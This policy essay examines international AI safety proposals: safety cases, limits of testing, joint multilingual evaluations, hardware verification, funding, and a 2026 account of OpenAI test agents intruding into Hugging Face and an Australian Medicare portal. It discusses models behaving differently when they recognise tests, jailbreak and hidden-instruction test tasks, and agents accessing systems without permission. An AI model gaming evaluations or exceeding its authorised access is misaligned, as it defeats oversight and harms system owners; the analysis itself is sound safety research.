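States could run different versions of the framework, but the signatories wanted them to recognise one another's. Japan could then accept a safety case that French experts had approved, and the developer would not have to start again. Japanese officials would need to know that a French threshold means the same as their own, and they would need some way to check French claims. The third Venice proposal is about checking such claims.

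The signatories took the idea of safety cases from other industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, a developer usually writes the case before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. The paper also distinguishes safety cases from the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. A framework is a policy for the whole company, while a safety case concerns one system, so a company can have a good framework without a good argument that its newest model is safe.

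### How much a clean test proves

A short calculation bears out the signatories' view that testing alone is too coarse to guarantee safety. Suppose a tester gives a model n tasks and it behaves safely on all of them. Let p be the true probability that it fails on any one task. If the trials are independent, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, we look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

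(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If people give the model a million such tasks a day, it could still fail almost 10,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure. One failure in those three million would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

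Whether 1% is good enough depends on the failure. It may be tolerable for rude replies, but it is plainly intolerable for usable instructions for a biological weapon. The red lines all concern harms of the second kind.

The calculation also depends on two favourable assumptions. The first is that the grader notices every failure. If the grader misses half of them, 300 apparently clean trials show only that the failure rate is below 2%. The second is that the test tasks resemble the tasks people will actually set, but an attacker looks for requests that the tester did not think of.

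The inference is weaker still if the model recognises that it is being tested. In their July 2026 guidance, the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warn that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests an evaluation, and that it may have noticed even if it does not mention it. Suppose a model recognises 270 of the 300 tests and behaves well on those, regardless of how it would behave elsewhere. Only the other 30 trials are then evidence about ordinary use, and the bound rises from 1% to about 10%. If it recognises all 300, the tester has learnt nothing about ordinary use, and another three million trials of the same kind would not help. The tester cannot correct for this without knowing how many tests the model recognised.

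In other industries, confidence in safety comes from more than repeated testing. Nuclear engineers measure how often pumps and valves fail and analyse how the parts depend on one another, rather than running a reactor a million times to see whether it melts down. A safety case for an AI model likewise has to draw on more than test scores. It could include arguments that the model lacks a skill needed to cause harm, or that other safeguards would catch a failure. An auditor with access to training records could check some of these claims.

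### Six qualities of a risk assessment

The network's members came closest to this subject on 20 November 2024, as they gathered in San Francisco for their first meeting. In their joint statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes listed six qualities that a risk assessment should have:

- Actionable: the result leads to proportionate countermeasures.
- Transparent: the assessors disclose methods and results as far as they safely can.
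- Comprehensive: the assessors use several methods and connect their findings to harm in the real world.
- Multistakeholder: people from companies, universities, government and civil society take part.
- Iterative: the assessors repeat the work before and after release.
- Reproducible: independent evaluators can replicate and verify it.

Most of these qualities would improve a safety case. For example, the members wanted estimates that evidence could refute and assessments throughout development. But they mentioned neither safety cases nor audits, and they did not require anyone to carry out the assessments they described, so a developer could ignore all six qualities without breaking a commitment to the network.

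The members wrote that an assessment should also consider how AI might help with the world's great problems, and they kept the freedom to make their own trade-offs between risks and benefits. The red lines in the Venice framework do not allow such trade-offs, so a model that might help terrorists build a weapon fails even if it is very good at designing vaccines.

### The three joint tests

The members published three joint testing exercises, all within the network's first nine months.

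| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Four agent models, anonymised |
| Tasks | Maths, reading, questions in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking |
| Leaders | US, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| Other named participants | None | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, US | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
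| Main lesson | Small differences in method change scores | Automated graders need human checks | Testers must examine an agent's steps as well as its result |

#### November 2024: one model, three scores

In the first exercise, a trial run, American, British and Singaporean testers ran some standard public tests on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. At least two of the tests were so easy that leading models already scored near the top, but the testers chose them anyway because they wanted to learn how to test together.

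*A Pilot Testing Exercise* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) reports that Singapore first measured a model's accuracy on a set of school maths problems at 89.9%, while Britain got 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning, and that their software extracted the final answers differently. After the corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

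On a reading test, the Americans scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. No team had made a mistake, and debugging could not remove the gap. It arose mainly because the Americans had spent more time writing instructions that brought out the model's best performance.

Suppose that governments using the Venice framework had agreed on a threshold of 80 on a hacking test, and that the institutes' scores had varied as much as they did here. The American institute would report that the model had crossed the threshold, and the other two would report that it had not. The developer would then have to produce a safety case in one country but not in the others. Mutual recognition is impossible until testers agree on how much effort to put into a test.

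#### February 2025: ten languages

For the second exercise, the members translated about 6,000 prompts to test two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or with breaches of privacy or copyright. Others were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and a third AI model graded the answers before human speakers checked them.

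*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human evaluators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

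The automated grader was a bigger problem. It disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, and the rate exceeded 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, they disagreed when the model gave a warning and then the harmful help anyway. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model explained the requirements for the sample and recommended a lawyer. The grader accepted the answer because of the warning, and the human rejected it because the detail amounted to assistance. A developer who used such a grader for a safety case would miss harmful answers that seem responsible because they include a warning.

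British testers also ran Mistral Large on two sets of hacking tasks, one of them from France. Having learned from the first exercise, the members agreed on the test settings beforehand and avoided much of the later reconciliation.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns readers not to treat its results as a sign that any system is safe or fit for release, which is the conclusion a safety case is meant to support.

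#### July 2025: agents

The third exercise, on AI agents, was the most ambitious. In one task, a user asked the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one tweet contained a password. A safe agent would leave it out or ask first. Other tasks were openly criminal or required the agent to read a document containing a hidden malicious instruction.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives a pass rate of about 40% in English, slightly above the overall rate for other languages. The better model's highest pass rate in any language was about 57%, and the other's was about 35%. These low rates do not measure how often an agent would do harm, because agents could fail for other reasons. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task outright or, in some cases, if it could not operate the tools.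 The tools were simulated, which kept the test harmless but made it less realistic.

The members produced the full set of roughly 1,500 tasks by translating about 160 originals. An agent that handles a task safely in French will probably do so in English too, so the translations are not independent trials. Even if an agent had passed every task, 160 independent tasks could not have supported an upper bound on its failure rate lower than about 2%.

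Two AI graders disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of the agents' runs, and in most languages they were too lenient. The members concluded that such graders cannot yet replace people for this work. They also recommended recording agents' reasoning, since an agent may plan something unsafe and then fail to carry it out.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests. They varied settings such as the number of attempts and the amount of text an agent could process. Doubling that amount from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, brought almost no additional successes. They also found faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the tests may have understated what the models could do. Understating ability is the worse error for an early-warning threshold, because a dangerous model would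 stay below it.

#### Who ran the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each of the ten members did in the three exercises. The leading institutes always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya began by reviewing answers in Kiswahili and later designed new fraud tasks, but the published reports do not show it running a model. Canada's record is similar, so national income does not explain this division of work. Adan and colleagues cannot tell whether either country chose its role.

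The division matters more for mutual recognition than it did for these experiments, because an institute that contributes translations but cannot repeat a test has to take another government's result on trust. In the agent exercise, the automated graders were also least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya is the only member country where Kiswahili is widely spoken, and its institute had no control over the graders.

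The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise that the network had published by November 2026. None of the three was an audit. The first two used models that anyone could download, and the published accounts of all three describe no access to a developer's staff or records. In the second and third, the members anonymised the scores, which was reasonable in a study of methods but meant that nobody outside the network could hold a developer to its results.

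### The network drops "safety" from its name

The members adopted the network's present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became the coordinator. The UK government attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress". Adam Beaumont, the interim director of Britain's institute, said it would help partners develop rigorous and practical tests. The British press release uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name.

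NIST says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its institute takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It also promises to advocate for US interests in the network. These aims differ from the Venice signatories' wish to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation apart from geopolitical rivalry.

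Several members had already made similar changes to their own names. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, and the Trump administration renamed the American one later that year. In 2026 NIST also removed "Safety" from the name of its consortium of companies and universities. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes that change as part of a wider shift under President Trump. Given this sequence, it is plausible that the United States influenced the network's new name, but no published document shows who proposed it. The Japanese, Canadian and Singaporean institutes still call themselves safety institutes.

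The new name fits what the members had been doing all along. More than a year before the change, when "safety" was still in the name, they had described their first exercise as a study of methods. They did, however, stop publishing joint tests and start publishing advice.

### Advice for evaluators

The members published their areas of consensus in February 2026. Besides the points about clear objectives and plain language, they agreed that evaluators should state their uncertainties and justify any claim about real-world effects. NIST noted that much of this reflected work its own institute was already doing.

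According to AISI, the network's members agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but did not know how best to do it. A system includes the tools, filters and instructions around a model, and a safety case is about a system in a particular use. The members had also not settled how much evaluators should disclose when details of a method might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. AISI reported after the July meeting in Seoul that Canada's institute had since argued for as much openness as possible, except for sensitive material such as data on chemical weapons or successful jailbreaks.

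The members completed guidance on automated evaluation for that meeting and based several of its instructions on lessons from the joint tests. Under the guidance, evaluators should compare an automated grader with human judgements on a representative sample, keep full logs and record every setting. The members also call it best practice to agree on a test's plan before running it, an idea that came up after the mismatched maths scores of 2024.

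The most useful instruction may be to adjust the method and score the model on different questions. People who adjust their prompts until a model does well, and then report the score on the same questions, will exaggerate its ability. The members therefore suggest trying out the method on a few questions, then, as a rule of thumb, adjusting it on 70% to 80% and saving the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. A set of 100 questions might leave 30 for this. If a model solved none of them, the evaluator could say only that it probably solves fewer than 10% of such questions, which is weak support for a claim that it lacks a dangerous skill.

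Besides tests of propensity and the interpretation of results, the members left out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether a model makes a person better at a harmful task. For agents, they refer readers to guidance by NIST and others. A developer who had to argue that a model above a threshold was safe would need most of what the members left out.

### Britain's own work on safety cases

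One member, UK AISI, worked on safety cases, but outside the network's programme. It announced in *Safety cases at AISI* that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that yet existed, with a focus on loss of human control.

UK AISI's *Safety Cases* lists five pieces that the institute published between December 2024 and June 2025. One is a general account, and each of the other four sets out a different kind of argument. The simplest argument is that a system cannot do the dangerous thing at all. The institute wrote a template for this argument with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, using cyberattacks as the example. According to UK AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, developers could use it for some current systems.

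The argument no longer holds once a model acquires the ability, and the other pieces cover what a developer might argue then. One covers control, meaning measures that contain a model even if it tries to cause harm, and another covers safeguards against misuse. The most speculative covers debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot the errors.

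*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) describes safety cases as a way for companies to act on their safety frameworks. *Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues) links them to the commitments companies made around the Seoul summit. These are research papers and advice. No British law requires a developer to use the templates, and the institute cannot reject a bad safety case.

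There is little sign that the Venice statement inspired this work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces part of it to an earlier framework by Clymer and colleagues, which the institute built on directly. People who study AI risk already knew the subject, and the signatories and the institute could both have taken it from them.

The British work also shows a difficulty with the Venice proposal, whose signatories demanded high confidence. The institute warned against expecting that from the 2024 sketches, because the field lacked established theory and practice. Its alignment team studies how to keep AI systems from pursuing harmful aims. In the team's research agenda, UK AISI stated that no known technical safeguard is reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence, roughly the level at which AI matches people across most tasks. The team uses its sketches mainly to find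 the gaps.

If that judgement is right, a government that applied the framework strictly would have to stop the most advanced models until the science improved. Some of the signatories would probably accept this, since in the longer term they wanted a regime to prevent models that could cause a global catastrophe. A government unwilling to stop them would have to accept weaker arguments than the signatories asked for. Even a weak safety case has some value, because the developer has to write down its assumptions, which an auditor can then challenge.

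### Measurement as a first step or a substitute

There are strong reasons to adopt common measurement methods. A safety case depends on evidence, and three government teams at first disagreed about how well one model did school maths. Without shared methods, a developer could choose the evaluator whose prompts gave the most favourable score. According to the network's guidance, the EU's code of practice already requires European developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Regulators can use the network's advice to judge whether they are.

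*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) compares today's AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, regards the network as one of the most tangible results of the AI summits and wants to link it to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

Her comparison also points to a lack of enforcement power. A crash test does most for road safety when a manufacturer cannot sell a car that fails it. The network's members have been designing the test, but most of them have no power to keep a model off the market. If an evaluator looks for faults and finds none, the model is released by default. Under the Venice framework, release would wait until the developer had made a convincing argument for the model's safety. Better tests improve the evidence in both cases but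 do not change who bears the burden of proof.

There is also some reason to think that the members are measuring for another purpose. Their guidance is for evaluators who help businesses and governments decide how to adopt AI, and one of its examples is a company that uses AI to screen job applicants. This work is legitimate, but it requires different tests from those a government would need to judge whether a model was approaching a red line, and an institute with 30 employees has to choose which tests to run.

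"Replaced" is still slightly unfair, because the network never accepted the demand for safety cases, and an institute without legal powers could not have imposed one. The stronger criticism is that the members have announced no plan for deciding what a developer must do when its agent fails a test. If measurement is preparation for safety cases, one would expect the members to be working towards thresholds, or at least towards a common view of what should follow a worrying score. In July 2026 they excluded the interpretation of results from their guidance and named the testing of agents, where better tests are badly needed, as their next priority.

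## Research on independent verification, and who pays for it

When an auditor finds a model safe, a rival government has little reason to believe the auditor. In their third proposal, the Venice signatories called for a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds to pay for research that could give rival governments a reason. The funds would support basic research on AI safety and the development of methods for checking safety claims.

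### The proposed funds

The signatories wanted many funders so that the research would stay independent. In the text that IDAIS published, the summary lists governments and philanthropists as funders, but the longer passage adds corporations. AI companies could therefore help pay for the methods that others use to check them.

The funds were to grow to "a significant fraction of global AI research and development expenditures". The version that Gardels printed sets the target at a third. Neither version gives a starting sum or a date, or explains how to count the expenditures. Including the computing power that companies use for training, for example, would make a large difference to the total.

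At first, states would use the verification methods to check developers' test results and whether promised safeguards were in place. Later they might use them on one another, for instance to confirm that each had declared its large training runs. That order is sensible because a government can force companies on its own territory, but not other states, to admit inspectors.

The methods also have to protect both sides' secrets. A developer will not hand a foreign inspector its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model. The inspector needs to keep the test questions secret, because a developer who saw them could train the model to pass.

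Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, argue that work on verifying a treaty can begin before the treaty is written, because much of it is the same whatever the rules turn out to be. An inspector always has to establish which models, data and code a developer used, and can then run whatever tests the treaty requires. They admit that a state could perfectly verify compliance with a rule that does not reduce the danger.

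### Three claims and how to check them

The signatories named three methods of verification: independent audits, software such as audit trails, and mechanisms on AI chips. The table pairs each method with one claim, although a strong check would combine methods.

| Claim | Main route | What the inspector learns | What stays secret | Readiness in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluation result is genuine | Outside audit | The score, and which model and test produced it | Weights and test questions | Prototype on a small model |
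| A promised safeguard is in place | Software records | Whether the running software matches the approved version | Weights and users' conversations | Prototype that identifies the model; no trial with a safeguard |
| A large training run was declared | Mechanisms on or near chips | Where the chips are and what kind of work they do | Weights, data and code | Location checks fairly close; secure meters years away |

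#### That an evaluation result is genuine

An auditor can already visit a company and watch a test, but the other government still has to rely on the auditor's word. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms from deployable to speculative and considered physical inspection the only verification method that was ready.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that removes much of this reliance. It uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The audit works as follows:

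1. The enclave starts up, and the hardware signs a record of the software running inside it, using a secret key that nobody can extract.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. One then sends in the encrypted model and the other the encrypted test.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score.
4. The score goes into a public log with signed fingerprints of the model and the test. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

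Anyone can then confirm that this model got this score on this test, without seeing the model or the questions.

The team ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on a small Llama 3.1 model. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the $0.12 cost on an ordinary graphics chip, and was about 110 times slower. The paper's introduction gives a cost ratio of 21.7, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times on graphics chips that have their own enclaves.

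They also had to compress the model to make it fit, which lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 58.9% to 51.4%. An audit of a compressed model could understate a dangerous ability, so a regulator would want the full model tested.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the problem as nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but questions whether existing hardware is secure enough for use between states. According to Ansari, as of spring 2026 enclaves on graphics chips could still protect only one chip at a time, while developers train the most advanced models on hundreds or thousands.

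The users of the prototype also have to trust Amazon, which supplied the enclaves. A Chinese inspector might not, and an American one might refuse to trust a Chinese supplier. They could run the audit on both kinds of hardware and compare the results, but then a flaw in either would expose the model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this problem for whole clusters of chips by fingerprinting the data going in and out, without relying on a processor that both sides trust.

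Even a perfect enclave shows only that the score is genuine. If the model behaved well because it recognised the test, the score would be misleading despite the inspector's cryptographic proof.

#### That a promised safeguard is in place

A developer's safety case might rely on a filter that blocks requests for help with making a virus. An auditor who sees the filter working on Monday cannot know whether the company turned it off on Tuesday, so the auditor needs a record that continues after the visit.

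The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues includes a record of this kind. Before loading a model for use, the enclave checks the model's fingerprint against the public log and refuses to load it if they don't match. Each answer comes with a signed record that links it to the question, the model and the audit score. The team did not try this with a filter, but it could work if the software fingerprinted by the hardware included the filter. Without reading anyone's conversations, an inspector would learn that the approved filter was running, but not whether users had found a way round it.

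Fingerprints are also too strict, because developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, and the smallest change produces a new fingerprint. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* suggests more elaborate audit trails, which could show that the released model is a slightly changed version of the tested one. For now, evaluators can repeat some of their tests on the public version and see whether it behaves similarly. This needs no special hardware, but a dishonest developer who recognised the evaluators' account could serve them a safer model than everyone else gets.

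Ansari concludes that enclaves need more research before governments can rely on them this way. Researchers have repeatedly broken into an earlier type made by Intel, and inspectors checking on a state would face better-equipped opponents than most companies do.

#### That a large training run was declared

This claim is the hardest to check, because the inspector has to show that something did not happen. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into verifying that the declared runs are as described, that known data centres are not doing anything else, and that there are no hidden data centres.

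During a declared training run, a developer could save snapshots of the model. Inspectors would repeat some of the steps between snapshots on a computer that both sides trust and check whether the results match. This would expose some secrets to the trusted computer but not to the inspectors. Ansari classifies the method as needing research.

Inspectors could watch for other work in a known data centre by using a meter on each chip that counts its operations. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters, but the company designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against an owner who wants to cheat. He cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If chip companies had started when his paper appeared in April 2026, the secure meters would be in wide use between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. Ansari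 also warns that such controls are practical only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and that this may not last.

Sensors outside the chip might be available sooner. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one graphics chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, such as answering prompts. Software then raised an alarm whenever the pattern looked different, without needing examples of cheating. When he hid training among the permitted work, the software caught nearly all of it, usually within seconds and without access to the model or its data.

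Kimpson used a small model on a single chip hosted by Amodo, a British company that develops verification tools. The software raised one false alarm in almost nine hours. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce over 1,000 false alarms an hour, although a real training run would set off many chips at once, which might help inspectors distinguish it from false alarms. A more serious problem is that an operator who secretly trains a model during the initial recording can teach the software to treat training as normal, so that later training raises no alarm.

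Location checks are closer to use. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip of at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The check doesn't show what the chip is doing. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes location checks mainly for enforcing American export controls, and points out that the experience could help governments prepare for broader AI agreements.

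No sensor helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, and may miss smaller ones. A rough calculation shows how much a developer could do at such a site. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, the site performs 4 × 10¹⁸. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations:

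10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

A site at the limit of satellite detection could therefore train a model above the European threshold in a month. A run 100 times as large would take it almost eight years, so satellites are still useful for finding the largest projects. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other checks do if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. They also report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the remaining chips have known owners, but between hundreds of thousands and millions do not.

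Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying can reveal what instruments miss. Baker and colleagues include these methods among their six layers of verification, and governments could start using them at once. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The technical layers could become reliable, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade them until research makes substantial progress. In July 2025 they named AI safety institutes among the bodies that could fund that research.

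### What the network and its members funded

The research funding that the members announced in November 2024 was for work on synthetic content, not independent verification. NIST's US fact sheet breaks the sum down by funder.

| Funder | Pledge in US dollars |
|---|---|
| USAID, the American aid agency | 3.8 million for one year |
| Knight Foundation | 3 million |
| South Korea | 1.8 million a year for four years |
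| Australia's national science agency | 1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropists | 1 million |
| Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation | 250,000 |

These amounts add up to about $11.3 million if we count one year of funding each from South Korea and Australia, which fits the announced total of "more than $11 million". The American share also covered wider work on responsible AI in developing countries, so less than the total was for synthetic content.

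Research on labelling AI-generated pictures can help someone check where a picture came from, but not whether a company tested its model. The members continued with this subject in 2025, when Australia and Canada led work on a network research agenda for AI-generated content, according to Australia's Department of Industry.

Britain's later grants came closest to the Venice funds of any member's. AISI started with a £5 million programme. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes it as offering up to £200,000 a project for work on misuse and the protection of critical systems. AISI then set up the Alignment Project, for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Greenberg's *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project* lists Canada's safety institute, Anthropic and Amazon among the original backers.

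By February 2026 the Alignment Project had more than £27 million and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other supporters included Microsoft, Australia's safety institute and several philanthropic funders. Bengio sat on the advisory board. Public and private money from several countries went into safety research, as the signatories had wanted. But AISI ran the project, no Chinese organisation was among the named supporters, and the government's announcement did not mention methods for one state to check another.

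Much larger commitments followed in October 2026. The British government promised AISI another £120 million for testing and research, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Nvidia said it would provide $250 million over five years for British safety research. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, notes that this is access to computing power through Nvidia's cloud partners and that nobody had agreed on the details. Some of the money and computing power could go to verification, though neither report mentions it.

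#### How little went to verification

The head of Amodo, who writes as tomsmilton, estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that by August 2026 the world had spent less than £15 million on technical verification research for international coordination, and that around 15 engineers worked on it full-time. He acknowledges that his company would profit from more spending, so the estimate deserves some caution. But it is consistent with the technical papers, in which a test on a single graphics chip counts as a serious trial.

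The £15 million for verification, which covers all years and all countries, is less than a quarter of the £66 million that the AI Security Institute alone receives per financial year. The institute's funding covers all its work, including tests and salaries, but doesn't include what companies and universities spend.

The gap must be far wider when measured against worldwide spending. If the Alignment Project spent its £27 million in a single year, it would meet Gardels' target of a third only if the whole world spent no more than £81 million a year on AI research and development. OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's planned biosecurity laboratory alone.

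There is no sign that the network has a programme on verification between states, although intelligence agencies may be doing unpublished work. In November 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) still listed verification as something AISI could take up. The paper also mentions an £11 million British fund for new assurance technologies, but presents it as support for a domestic industry that checks AI products. That industry's customers would be companies and public bodies rather than treaty inspectors.

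### Independent of whom?

People use "independent" to mean several things in this debate. Suppose AISI tests an American model and finds that it cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. The test is independent of the developer because civil servants ran it. The network's members offer this kind of independence in both their national work and their joint tests, as long as developers give them access or publish their models.

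The test is not independent of the British government, which pays AISI and could have reasons to please an American company or the White House. Research is independent of any one government if several pay for it and none can choose the questions or suppress the results. The network provides a little of this independence because its members compare methods and publish together, which gives them a fair chance of finding one institute's mistake or bias. Yet each government controls its own institute, and at its launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described its members as institutes and "government mandated offices". The Alignment Project has a wider range of funders, but a British agency runs it.

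None of this would help a Chinese official who had to decide whether to believe the result. If all ten members had paid for the test, the official would have to trust ten foreign governments instead of one. Verification between states would let the official confirm the claim using hardware that Chinese engineers had inspected. The network does not offer this kind of verification, which states that distrust each other need most. Its members rarely need it among themselves because they are mostly allies.

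The network's members have some of the skills that verification requires. In their joint tests they learned to reproduce one another's results and find out why scores differed, as an inspector would have to do. But every team in those tests was trying to get the right answer, whereas testing a verification method requires one team to cheat while another tries to catch it. The head of Amodo wants AISI to host such experiments. He cites the mock weapons inspections that Britain held at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to find out whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. He estimates that a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead.

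## The AI agent intrusions of 2026 as a test of emergency arrangements

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered other people's computer systems without permission. A group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. Another got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Neither intrusion was a catastrophe, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen patients' records, but both were the kind of incident the Venice signatories wanted authorities to hear about quickly. Enough documents are public to trace the warnings almost day by day.

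### Who knew what, and when

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Who detected it | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later review |
| OpenAI linked its agents to it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the system's owner | 20 July | 10 September |
| Governments OpenAI told | EU authorities, by mid-September | Australia, 10 September |
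| Public announcement | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 23 September by the prime minister |
| Duty to report | Doubtful in the US, arguable in the EU | No specific duty in Australia |

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack and that the company had used its own AI to detect and analyse it.

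OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about whether its own data was affected. In its technical report, OpenAI describes how it discovered its own part in the incident. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alarm about odd activity in the company's research systems, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part in a public statement on 21 July.

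The public learned of the intrusion five days after 11 July, and learned whose agents were responsible ten days after that date. Both disclosures were quick for a security incident, and they happened without any government's help.

It is unclear whether any law required OpenAI to report the breach. Californian officials said it fell below their state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published on 18 September by the research organisation GovAI. LawAI, a legal research group, examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois and found the answer "far from clear". GovAI also reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities. It is debatable whether EU rules required this, because they mainly cover models on the market, and the model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

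#### Medicare

The Medicare warning took far longer. An OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines when it entered the portal and read some non-public files. Nobody noticed at the time. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched billions of past test and training runs for misbehaviour, and it had recorded the Medicare access by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives this date in a timeline based on almost 100 pages of messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

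The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* puts the agent's access on 18 June and OpenAI's notice on 10 September. The gap was 83 days rather than 84, because the first date is in California time and the second is in Australian time. In Australian time, the agent got in early on 19 June.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach in New York on 23 September, when it was already the 24th in Australia. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) carried his assurance that the agent was not believed to have reached personal information. In Australian time, the 97 days between the access and the announcement divide as follows:

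- For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know.
- For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew and Australia did not.
- For 14 days, the Australian government had the notice and the public did not.

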